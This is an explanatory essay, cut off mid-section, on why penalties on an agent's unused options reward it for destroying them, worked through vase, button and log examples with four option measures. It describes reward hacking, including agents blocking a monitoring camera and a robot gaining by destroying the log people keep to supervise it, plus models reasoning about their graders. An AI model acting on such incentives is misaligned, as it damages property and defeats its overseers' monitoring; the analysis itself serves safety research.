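# Why Penalizing Unused Options Rewards Agents for Destroying Them

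## The problem: charging an agent for what it could do

In AI safety, a penalty on influence lowers a system's score according to what it is able to do, whether or not it does it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a penalty as one way to keep machines from damaging their surroundings, but in the same passage raised the objection that a robot penalized for being able to break a vase can end the penalty by breaking it.

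The proposal came out of a longer discussion of side effects. Amodei and colleagues described a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot's objective doesn't include the vase, so if going through it is even slightly quicker than going around, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for knocking over the vase. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and no designer will think of everything. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for something more general to discourage. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room may already reflect what people want, and disturbances tend to move it away from that.

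"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first suggests penalizing changes that the robot makes. Its "Penalize Influence" proposal applies earlier, before the robot has changed anything of value. In the paper's example, it would be better for a cleaning robot to keep a bucket of water out of a room full of delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to pour any water there. The paper doesn't spell out what might go wrong, but the robot could stumble, a new instruction could change its plan, or the designers could have misjudged what the plan was.

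The 2016 proposal measured influence using *empowerment*, a measure from information theory of how far an agent's actions can determine its future state. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with a key to the door has more. Other researchers had rewarded agents for increasing their empowerment, which led the agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. The 2016 proposal was to penalize empowerment instead.

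They added that the idea as written "would not quite work." Two of their objections concern empowerment as a measure of impact, and the third applies more broadly. A naive penalty of this kind, they wrote, can create perverse incentives, such as "destroying a vase in order to remove the option ..." The 2016 paper makes this argument in one sentence, with no derivation or experiment. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) repeated the warning about perverse incentives, also in one sentence.

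The first of the paper's two vases breaks because the objective doesn't account for it. The second breaks because a safety term does, and this can happen even when the vase isn't in the robot's way.

### Agents, rewards and menus

To work out when a robot would do this, we need some standard terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Murphy (2025) defines them in *Reinforcement Learning*. The *agent* is the system that chooses actions, in this case the robot, and the environment is everything outside it. In the simplest models, a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, such as moving one square to the left, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy*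 is the rule that picks an action in each state. Each step also yields a *reward*, a number that depends on the state and the action, and the best policy has the largest expected total reward.

Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent will receive from that state onward under a given policy. Penalties are negative rewards, and small ones that recur can add up to a lot. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step forever lowers a state's value by 10.

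Designers usually attach a safety penalty by subtracting it from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d

where r is the task reward, d is the size of the penalty and β is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much the penalty matters next to the task. They explain the weight with two cases. In one, a vase stands on the shortest route and going around it costs a little time. In the other, the task is to make an omelette, which nobody can do without breaking eggs. A flat rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward for it. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette.

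A designer can set the penalty's weight too low or too high. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested agents with a related penalty in gridworlds, toy environments where the agent moves around a small grid. In one of them, low weights failed to prevent the side effects. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and the scaled penalty for ending the episode there equaled the weight, so at any weight above 1 the agent never finished its task.

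The remaining terms concern what an agent could do. An *option* is something the agent could do or bring about from its present situation, whether or not it ever does. An *unused option* is one that it holds but does not exercise under its current plan. The *menu* is the set of options open to it at a given time; economists also say opportunity set. An *option measure* is a rule that assigns a number to a menu, or to a state according to the options it offers, and empowerment is one such rule. (Reinforcement learning has another, technical use of "option," for a packaged routine that an agent can call up as if it were a single action. Murphy's overview covers those under hierarchical methods, and they are a separate matter.)

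A menu in this sense is a list of outcomes more than a list of moves. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, the agent has the same four moves in every state: left, right, up and down. An agent next to a vase and an agent in an empty room can make the same moves, but only the first can break a vase. Once the vase is broken, the agent still has all four moves but no longer has the option of breaking it.

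### Fines for acts and charges for abilities

An *act penalty* falls only when the agent takes a specified action. The robot loses 5 points, say, if it breaks the vase, and otherwise loses nothing. A *level penalty* falls at every step, in proportion to the option measure of the agent's present state. If m(s) stands for that measure in state s, the reward at each step becomes

r − β · m(s)

and no term in it refers to anything the agent has done.

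Suppose that delivering the box earns 1 point and takes ten steps, with the vase within reach the whole way. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and every option except breaking the vase. A robot that never touches the vase finishes with 1 point under the act penalty, but with 0.5 under a level penalty of 0.05 a step. If the robot smashes the vase on the way, the act penalty subtracts 5 points. The level penalty instead drops to zero for the rest of the trip, so under that scheme the robot loses points only while the vase is intact.

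Drivers face both kinds of charge. A careful driver pays no speeding fines, but a tax on owning a fast car is the same for careful and reckless drivers, and they can avoid it only by getting rid of the car.

A designer might want the second kind, a level penalty, mostly because a fine requires naming the offense. Leike and colleagues call listing safety constraints explicitly labor-intensive and brittle, and doubt that it would scale. In practice, designers patch the reward function by hand to steer the agent away from bad behavior. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that this is tedious and does nothing about side effects nobody foresaw or observed. They compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to state everything that an action does *not* change. A level penalty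 needs no such list because it penalizes control in general, which covers the socket, the wall and whatever else the designer forgot. It relies on an intuition, described by Turner and colleagues, that side effects tend to be larger when an agent has greater control.

A penalty on the ability to do harm also takes effect earlier than a penalty on the harm itself. A penalty for flooding the electronics applies only after the water has reached them, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to flood the room to discover the penalty. A penalty for carrying the bucket through the door applies while the floor is still dry. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the function right away, but that won't repair the equipment.

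The small examples reflect a larger worry about power. Resources, information and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent with a bad goal might seek them at people's expense. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a formal version of this claim but states that its theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Researchers dispute how much such results predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds truth in the general claim but concludes that it may have little predictive use unless near-absolute power is within reach. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading theorem does not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) traces the disagreement to the choice of power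 measure, assumed goals and time horizon.

The vase problem arises however that dispute is resolved. A badly chosen penalty can cause it even in a box-carrying robot that is neither power-seeking nor superintelligent. Researchers have also continued to propose penalties for power. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists "power aversion" as a research area and suggests using some models to estimate how much power others hold, then penalizing that power directly. Most of the technical work instead penalizes *changes* in what an agent could do, a different design with its own incentives. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on Turner and colleagues' version of that design.

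A level penalty handles the bucket as the 2016 proposal intended. The robot in the corridor can't flood the electronics unless it carries the water in, so it avoids the penalty by leaving the bucket where it is. But the vase is already in the room, so the robot has the option of breaking it just by being there. It has to act to lose that option, by walking out, locking the vase away, or smashing it. Smashing it may well be quickest, and the robot comes out ahead if the penalties it avoids are larger than any loss from smashing the vase.

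A robot already standing among the electronics with a full bucket is penalized for being able to spill the water. It can end the penalty by carrying the bucket back out or by spilling the water, and spilling takes fewer steps.

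## Why a charge on options pays for their removal

Whether it pays the robot to spill the water or break the vase comes down to a sum short enough to do by hand.

### The removal condition

As before, the agent receives r − β · m(s) at each step, where m(s) is the option measure of its current state. Assume that removing an option never raises m. This holds for any measure that works like a count of options, though some measures don't work that way.

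Suppose the agent can remove an option now at a one-time loss of c in time, energy or task reward. This lowers m by Δ from the next step on, so the penalty at each of those steps is βΔ smaller. Discounted to the present, these reductions are worth γβΔ, γ²βΔ, and so on. Since γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), they total βΔγ/(1 − γ).

Removal also has a cost beyond c, because the agent gives up whatever it would have gained by using the option later. Call the expected discounted value of that later use L. Removal pays when

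βΔ · γ/(1 − γ) > c + L

Suppose a robot works indefinitely in a room with one vase that has nothing to do with its task. The penalty weight β is 0.1, the measure counts 1 for each vase the robot could break (so Δ is 1), γ is 0.95, and L is zero. Breaking the vase takes time that would have earned the robot 1 point. The saving is 0.1 × 0.95/0.05, or 1.9 points, so the robot gains 0.9 points overall by breaking the vase. It should do so immediately, because each step of delay shrinks that gain by 5 percent.

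c and L include only what the robot's reward includes, so the vase's value to its owner doesn't count unless the reward includes it. The task hardly matters either, since a robot that smashes five such vases, one per step, gains about 4.1 points, roughly four times what it earned for delivering the box in the earlier example.

Under the earlier act penalty of 5, breaking the vase doesn't reduce any penalty and loses the robot 6 points in total, so the robot leaves it alone. A designer could also keep the level penalty and add the act penalty to it, which would raise c to 6 and protect the vase. But the designer would then have to name the vase in advance, which the level penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

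Most jobs end, which limits the saving. If n charged steps remain after the smash, the robot saves 1.9 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). That comes to 0.97 with 14 steps left and 1.02 with 15, so the robot gains from breaking the vase only if at least 15 charged steps remain. A designer who tested this robot only on ten-step jobs would never see it break the vase.

| Setting | Saving | Cost of breaking | Best policy |
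|---|---|---|---|
| Level penalty, β = 0.1, γ = 0.95, no end date | 1.9 | 1 | Break the vase |
| Same, 15 charged steps left | 1.02 | 1 | Break the vase |
| Same, 14 charged steps left | 0.97 | 1 | Leave it |
| β halved to 0.05, no end date | 0.95 | 1 | Leave it |
| β doubled to 0.2, no end date | 3.8 | 1 | Break the vase |
| β = 0.1, γ lowered to 0.9, no end date | 0.9 | 1 | Leave it |
| β = 0.1, γ raised to 0.99, no end date | 9.9 | 1 | Break the vase |
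| Act penalty of 5, no level penalty | 0 | 6 | Leave it |

Under an act penalty, a designer can make the robot more careful by raising the fine, but under a level penalty, raising the weight β increases the robot's gain from breaking the vase. At β = 0.2, the robot needs only six remaining charged steps to justify breaking it, instead of 15. Lowering β below about 0.053 would save this vase, but it would also weaken the penalty for carrying a bucket of water in among the electronics, because β sets both how strongly the robot avoids new options and how strongly it is drawn to destroying the ones it has.

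### Why unused options go first

L is never negative, because an agent that holds an option can always ignore it. So without the penalty, an agent that plans well has no reason to remove an option if the act of removal itself loses any reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that, under certain conditions, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open, particularly where something could shut the agent down or destroy it.

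A level penalty changes this most for options the agent doesn't plan to use. L, the task reward the agent would lose without an option, is large for options it relies on and zero or close to it for unused ones, so only the effort required deters the agent from removing those.

This is awkward for the original proposal because the robot in Amodei and colleagues' example never intended to pour the water in its bucket. Once the bucket is in the room, a robot that needs the water later has a reason to keep it, so the robot with no use for the water would be the first to flood the room to escape the penalty.

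For a vase that stands in the robot's path, c is negative, and the level penalty only adds a second reason to break it.

### Using an option up and closing it off

When the robot breaks the vase, it uses up its option to break it. An agent can also remove an option without exercising it, for example by welding shut a door it has no reason to go through. If each action lowers m by Δ, the penalty falls by the same amount in both cases.

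The difference matters a lot to the designer. If the worry was that the robot might wander into a server room, welding the door shut prevents that, though it also locks out the people who maintain the servers. But if the worry was that the robot might break the vase, a robot that breaks it to avoid the penalty causes the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

Exercising an option removes it only when the agent can't repeat the act, as with breaking, burning, spilling or deleting something. A robot that rings a bell can ring it again, so ringing it doesn't lower the charge. But many of the acts that a safety designer most wants to prevent are unrepeatable, because nobody can easily undo them.

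Suppose the robot can either break the vase or lock it in a cabinet and drop the key down a drain. It picks whichever leaves it further ahead. If it would lose 0.6 points by locking the vase away and 1 point by breaking it, it locks the vase away. If the cabinet is across the building and it would lose 1.5 points on the trip, it breaks the vase. Using a cabinet that the robot can reopen may not save it much, because the vase is still within reach, only a few steps further away. Breaking the vase is permanent, so the robot gets the full saving.

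### When removal doesn't pay

The incentive depends on both sides of the inequality, so it can fail for several different reasons.

Sometimes the agent can't remove the option. If the robot can open and close a steel door but can't lock or damage it, the charge for being able to open it is the same at every step, whatever the robot does. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) discusses the effect of subtracting a constant from every reward. This doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that goes on forever, but it can in an episodic task, which ends and starts over, because some policies finish sooner than others. If the constant is large enough, it becomes best to end the episode as fast as possible.

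Suppose the box-carrying robot, which earns 1 point for a ten-step delivery, could instead end the episode by leaving after one step. Ignoring discounting, leaving is better once the constant charge exceeds about 0.11 per step. Leaving doesn't remove the option of opening the door, but it stops the charge for that option. De Asis and colleagues restore the original ranking by deducting, when an agent finishes, the total discounted charge it would have incurred by continuing forever. With a charge of 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the deduction is 2 points. This works because the charge is constant. If the robot could lower the charge by breaking something, it would still have a reason to break it.

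Removal can also take too much effort to be worthwhile. Bolting the vase inside a heavy case might push c above 1.9, and the robot would then accept the charge. But c also depends on the robot. A stronger or faster one might need only a fraction of the time to break in, so replacing the robot with a newer model could make a safe room unsafe.

A task that needs an option gives the agent a reason to keep it, but only until the need ends. A robot that must pass through a door to reach its workplace won't weld the door shut beforehand. Once it is through, if it has no reason to come back, the door becomes another unused option. If 50 charged steps remain and welding deducts 1 point, the robot would save about 1.75 points by welding the door shut behind it.

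A possible future need can also keep the robot from removing an option, if the need is likely enough. Suppose there is a fixed chance at each step that the robot will need to go back through the door, and each such trip is worth some number of points. The option's expected worth per step is that chance times the points. With the numbers above and no end date, the robot keeps the door only if this worth is at least about 0.047 points. A trip needed once in 100 steps and worth 5 points is just enough. If the trip is worth only 4 points, the robot welds the door shut, even though being able to go back still has value to it.

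Finally, the agent may not look far enough ahead to count the saving. The saving disappears at γ = 0, and in the vase example, breaking the vase benefits the agent only if γ exceeds about 0.91.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this kind of short-sightedness as a safety measure against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would reject. They did not study option penalties. In one of their gridworlds, the agent should push a single block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes one of the two blocks in front of the camera, it can get both into the hole and collect the reward twice.

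An agent that blocks the camera, like one that breaks the vase, gives something up now for a later gain. An agent that optimized only one step at a time didn't learn to block the camera. As Farquhar and colleagues had the agent optimize reward further into the future, it became more likely to do so.

A completely short-sighted robot would have trouble carrying a box for ten steps, since the reward comes at the end. MONA therefore has an overseer judge how useful each action will be later and adds that judgment to the immediate reward. But when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judgment with a score from playing out the rest of the episode with a frozen model, reward hacking came back in another of their tests. I expect the same problem with the vase, because a score based on how the episode turned out would include the avoided penalties and so would reward breaking it.

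Even γ = 0 protects the vase only if the charge drops one step after the removal, as the condition above assumes. If the designer instead applies the charge to the state that an action leads to, the charge drops in the same step as the removal. A robot with no foresight would then break the vase whenever doing so lost it less than 0.1 points.

### What the objective favors and what a trained agent does

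Some programs directly compute the policy that earns the most reward. The camera-blocking agent's policy came from value iteration, which calculates the value of each state by repeatedly passing later rewards back to the states that lead to them. Given an accurate model of the room and the numbers above, such a program would find that breaking the vase earns the most reward.

Training by trial and error is less dependable. It strengthens behavior that the agent has tried and that led to more reward. A robot that never breaks a vase during training gets no direct evidence that breaking one would increase its reward. Even if it breaks one, the benefit comes as a long run of slightly smaller penalties, which may be hard for a learning algorithm to trace back to the broken vase. The agent could also start training with habits that the new reward doesn't change.

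An accident in the MONA experiments shows how persistent such habits can be. In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan, and a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the rewritten version. In one run the researchers flipped the penalty's sign by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still didn't. Farquhar and colleagues think this was probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, and so rarely tried the behavior that would have earned the reward.

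A trained agent can also settle on behavior that doesn't score best under its objective. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing about AI, describes a simulated wolf that earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. The wolves had learned to run into the rock, which ended their game.

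The amounts happen to match the vase example, a single loss of 1 against a recurring charge of 0.1, although the wolf escaped the charge by ending the episode rather than by removing an option. Crashing made sense for a wolf that couldn't hunt. A 20-second chase with a one-in-twenty chance of success would score −1.5 on average, worse than the −1 for crashing. A competent wolf would do much better by hunting, because a sheep was worth 10 points. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more. In the vase example, more training could make the robot more likely to adopt the destructive policy, because that policy is the best one under the objective.

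Recent language models may be able to arrive at such a policy by reasoning rather than by accident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested two saved versions of models from the lineage of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to detect whether a model pursues its score. In 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, the models reasoned explicitly about how they would be graded, and in 39 to 42 percent they chose final actions aimed at the grader. Because the tasks targeted this behavior, these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, and the tests didn't involve penalties on options. But a model that thinks about its own scoring could work out that an intact vase is lowering its score, even if it had never broken one in training.

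## How the agent's options are measured, and what breaking an object does to the measure

The calculations so far have used an assumed drop of 1 in the option measure when a vase breaks. A designer building such a robot has to choose a formula for m(s), which determines Δ, the drop that makes destruction worthwhile for the robot. Four candidates from the technical literature are empowerment, reachability, attainable utility and POWER.

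### The four formulas

Empowerment treats the agent's actions as a message and the world as the channel that carries it. For a horizon of n steps from state s,

Emp_n(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions and Sₙ is the state they lead to. I is mutual information: the number of bits that someone would learn about the actions, on average, by looking at the resulting state. The maximum runs over all the probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions, so the figure depends on what the agent could do and not on what it plans to do. In the original version, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates, the agent commits to all n actions in advance. A later version lets it react along the way.

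When the results of actions don't depend on chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Two possible results make 1 bit and four make 2 bits. Chance lowers the figure. If a clumsy robot breaks a vase on only half its swings, the choice between swinging and not swinging gives it 0.32 bits instead of 1.

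Reachability takes one destination at a time. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γ_r is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over policies. At γ_r = 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, a state ten steps away scores 0.35, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. At γ_r = 1, distance stops mattering and the score is simply the chance of ever getting there. Adding up the scores for all destinations gives a measure of the whole menu. (Relative reachability, a change penalty, compares these scores with their values in a baseline state.)

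Attainable utility replaces destinations with goals. For a reward function R,

V_R(s) = max E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the present state s. This is the most reward the agent could collect from s if it pursued R. The designer picks a set of reward functions and averages the results. In attainable utility preservation, the change penalty of Turner and colleagues, the set need not contain the correct reward function. It does need a common scale, a point that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also makes: multiplying a reward function by ten describes the same goal but gives it ten times the influence on the average.

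POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, averages over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is again the most reward attainable from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per future step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

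### Three vases in one room

Suppose the robot can stand in any of 8 positions in a room with three vases, which it can break but not mend. Nothing happens by chance, the robot may stand still, and the horizon is long enough for it to reach every combination of position and intact or broken vases. There are 8 × 2³ = 64 reachable states, so empowerment is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. When the robot breaks a vase, 32 states remain and empowerment falls to 5 bits. Once it has broken all three, only the 8 positions remain, and empowerment is 3 bits.

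| Vases still whole | Reachable states | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 20 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 13.3 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.941 |
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.889 |

The count of reachable states is reachability at γ_r = 1, summed over all 64 destinations. The attainable utility column is an average over three reward functions, with γ = 0.95. Each function gives 1 point per step while one particular vase is whole. For POWER, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 1. The robot would then go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. With k reachable states, that reward averages k/(k + 1).

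Every column falls as vases break, so a level penalty on any of these measures shrinks with each vase the robot breaks. The number it breaks depends on the measure. Under the earlier example's terms, with γ at 0.95 and no end date, a penalty of 0.1 per bit of empowerment means that the robot saves 1.9 points and loses 1 for each vase, so it breaks all three. If the designer instead penalizes the number of reachable states, with the weight set so that breaking the first vase again saves 1.9 points, breaking the second saves only 0.95. That is less than the 1 point the robot would lose, so it stops after one.

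POWER drops most when the robot breaks the last vase. At a penalty weight of 2.1, the robot would lose points overall if it broke only one or two vases, but it would gain about 0.7 points if it broke all three in a row.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests that its result about keeping options open also applies to a room with a vase, where optimal policies would tend not to break the vase right away. A penalty on POWER instead encourages the agent to break it.

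The 32 states that become unreachable when the first vase breaks are the ones in which that vase is whole. The states in which it is broken are still reachable, and the robot is now in one of them. Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives a score of 1 to the state the agent is in. So if a designer penalized only the reachability of a broken vase, breaking it would raise the penalty, from 0.81 to 1 if the robot had been two steps from breaking it and γ_r is 0.9. But that designer would have to specify broken vases in advance, as with an act penalty.

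Attainable utility depends just as much on which reward functions the designer writes down. The table uses reward functions that need a whole vase. Under a function that rewards a broken vase, a robot one step from breaking it can earn 19 points, and 20 once it is broken, so penalizing attainable utility for that function alone would discourage the robot from breaking the vase. With one reward function of each kind, breaking the vase lowers the average from 19.5 to 10, and the robot again has a reason to break it. POWER has the same weakness. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* notes that a distribution concentrated on a reward for being shut down assigns the most POWER to the shutdown state.

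The table also assumes that nothing about a vase matters except whether it is whole or broken. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as relative to a chosen resolution, and here the choice changes the robot's behavior. Suppose the state also records how the shards are arranged, with 1,000 possible arrangements. The vase now has 1,001 possible conditions, and breaking it rules out only one of them. Empowerment falls by 0.0014 bits, too little to justify the effort. But if the room has a garbage chute, the robot can lower empowerment by almost 10 bits by dropping the vase down it, whole or in pieces, so the finer description gives the robot a stronger reason to get rid of the vase.

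### Where the numbers part from the harm

Amodei and colleagues objected that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it affects them. Their example is a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The agent can press it or not, so the button counts as one bit, the same as a vase. Listing every house separately in the state description doesn't change the count, because the agent can still produce only two results, all on or all off. If the agent had a separate switch for each house and enough time to use them, it would have a million bits of empowerment, although it could do no more damage than before.

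Suppose the button permanently cuts the power. A robot penalized for empowerment lowers its penalty as much by pressing the button as by breaking a vase. It could get the same reduction by wrecking the button, which would leave the lights on, but pressing it is probably quicker.

Counting reachable states doesn't solve this, since the button doubles the count as a vase does. POWER doesn't solve it either if each state's reward is an independent random number, because the number of dark houses then has no effect on the reward.

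In Amodei and colleagues' opposite case, someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. The agent's impact may be tiny, but every sequence of actions leaves a different record, so its empowerment reaches the maximum. With 5 possible actions and a horizon of 10 steps, there are 5¹⁰ sequences, which gives an empowerment of 23.2 bits, compared with 6 bits for the room and its vases.

The notebook also removes the reason to break the vases, because breaking them doesn't change the number of possible records and so no longer lowers empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) describes the same effect for an agent that can sense all its own past actions. But the robot can still lower its empowerment by 17.2 bits by permanently stopping the note-taking, as much as it would by breaking seventeen vases without the notebook. People who keep a log to supervise the robot would therefore give it a strong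 reason to destroy the log. A designer can avoid this by leaving the log out of the state description. Salge and colleagues note that restricting the calculation to location sensors makes empowerment a measure of control over location only. The designer then has to decide what to leave out, and anything left out no longer counts as an option.

Empowerment can also be high when the available actions do nothing useful or dangerous. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person who has one of four goals and three steps to act. The first lets the person flip any of seven switches that don't affect the goals, and its empowerment is 9 bits. The second lets the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty, but its empowerment is only 3.70 bits. A penalty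 on empowerment would be more than twice as large for the useless switches.

The researchers built that case to make the measures disagree. They also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no switch was useless. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that is higher when goals are more attainable. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So even in a favorable setting, empowerment is only a rough guide to what an agent could achieve.

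Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to whatever the reward turns out to be, when there are finitely many states and the reward could be in any of them, with none favored. The guarantee doesn't hold in continuous spaces, because an agent may be able to choose among any number of distinguishable results that are so close together that a smoothly varying reward is nearly the same for all of them. Empowerment then has no upper limit, even though the choice is worth almost nothing.

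Thorstad's "Dreamland" example raises a similar problem for counting options with POWER. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would value these states similarly because it would see that they are much alike. A measure that gives each state an independent random reward ignores this similarity, and a robot penalized for POWER would have a reason to stay out of Dreamland even though it is harmless.

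Empowerment as defined above also depends only on the final state. Suppose the button cuts the power for three steps, and then the lights come back on. At a horizon of ten steps, the final state is the same whether or not the robot pressed the button early on, so those early presses add nothing to the count. POWER does reflect the blackout if some of the reward functions depend on it, because POWER includes rewards along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of empowerment also reflects it, since that version covers the whole sequence of states.

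### How far ahead the measure looks

The designer chooses the horizon n, and small changes to it can matter a great deal. *Empowerment* points out that with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a room with the walls a step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. The survey also describes an experiment with a box that the agent can push and perceive. Empowerment is higher near the box because the agent can change where the box ends up, but a box the agent can't reach within n steps makes no difference.

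In a maze of 100 squares, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the robot can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. A robot penalized for empowerment could lower it by about 2 bits by walking from the best-connected square to the worst, without breaking anything. Over 100 steps, the robot can reach every square from any other, so empowerment is the same everywhere and walking away no longer reduces the penalty.

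The same is true of the room with the vases. Suppose the horizon is long, nothing happens by chance, and only the robot changes the room. Then the robot can never gain reachable states, because it can already reach anything it could reach later. It can lose them only by doing something it can't undo. With a short horizon, the robot can lower its penalty by retreating to a corner, but the measure leaves out dangers that take longer to unfold. A long horizon includes those dangers, but then the robot can lower its penalty only through irreversible acts.

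Lengthening the horizon n doesn't always make empowerment converge. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a case in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, however large n becomes. For a simple example, suppose an agent starts at a hub with three dead-end spokes and must move at every step. After an odd number of steps, it can be at the end of any of the three spokes, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number, it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

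A discount factor avoids the sharp cutoff, but it also sets a timescale. Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment in a gridworld with a narrow doorway, using two discount factors. At 0.5, the high values lay at the doorway and in the middle of each half of the room. At 0.95, they lay along the doorway.

Computing time also limits the choice of n. The number of action sequences is the number of actions raised to the power n, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes, so with 5 actions, each additional step multiplies the work by five. Salge and colleagues therefore try a random sample of sequences and count the results. With 100 samples, the chance of finding a particular result is 63 percent if one sequence in 100 produces it, but only 1 percent if one in 10,000 does. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) gives the example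 of a bridge that may have many states on the far side, but that the agent can cross only by a few exact sequences of moves. A penalty based on sampling may fail to penalize a dangerous option that takes a precise series of steps.

POWER can overstate what an agent can do, because it assumes the agent will find the best policy. It counts a robot in front of a locked safe as able to open it, because some combination works, even if the robot doesn't know it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the same point with a winning lottery ticket and offers a variant of POWER that counts only the policies the agent would come up with.

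### What a minimizer would destroy first

Suppose the room with the three vases also contains a pack of cards, and the horizon is long enough for the robot to put the cards in any order. The 52! possible orders add about 226 bits to the robot's empowerment. A robot penalized for empowerment would burn the pack before breaking a vase, unless burning it took over 200 times as much effort. A vase, the million-house button and a bucket of water over the electronics each add one bit, so the robot would treat them as equal and start with whichever was easiest to get rid of.

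The robot might also start with a harmless act, such as dropping a key down a drain. Suppose the key opens a second room just like the first, with 8 positions and three vases of its own, and that the state lists only positions and vases. With the key, the robot can reach 16 × 2⁶ = 1,024 states, or 10 bits. If it drops the key while it is in the first room, it can reach only 8 × 2³ = 64 states, or 6 bits. That lowers the measure by 4 bits, while breaking all three vases in the first room would lower it by only 3.

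A robot penalized for the number of reachable states would burn the cards too. It would then have almost no reason to break the vases, because they account for only a few dozen states, far fewer than it removed by burning the cards. If the designer discounts reachability by distance, nearby objects count more than distant ones, regardless of what the objects can do. With independent random rewards, POWER is so close to 1 while the robot can rearrange the cards that breaking a vase or pressing the button makes no noticeable difference until the cards are gone.

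With attainable utility, whether the robot presses the button first depends on the designer's reward functions. If none of them involves the electricity supply, the robot gains nothing by pressing it. A conscientious designer might add one that gives a point per step for every house with its lights on. At γ = 0.95, that function is worth 20 million points before the robot presses the button and zero afterward. Unless the designer scales the function down, the robot will press the button first.

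## What economists' measures of choice would have an agent destroy

Economists have devised measures of menus for decades, mostly to explain why a larger menu is worth having. A designer could use any of these measures as m(s) and put a minus sign in front of it.

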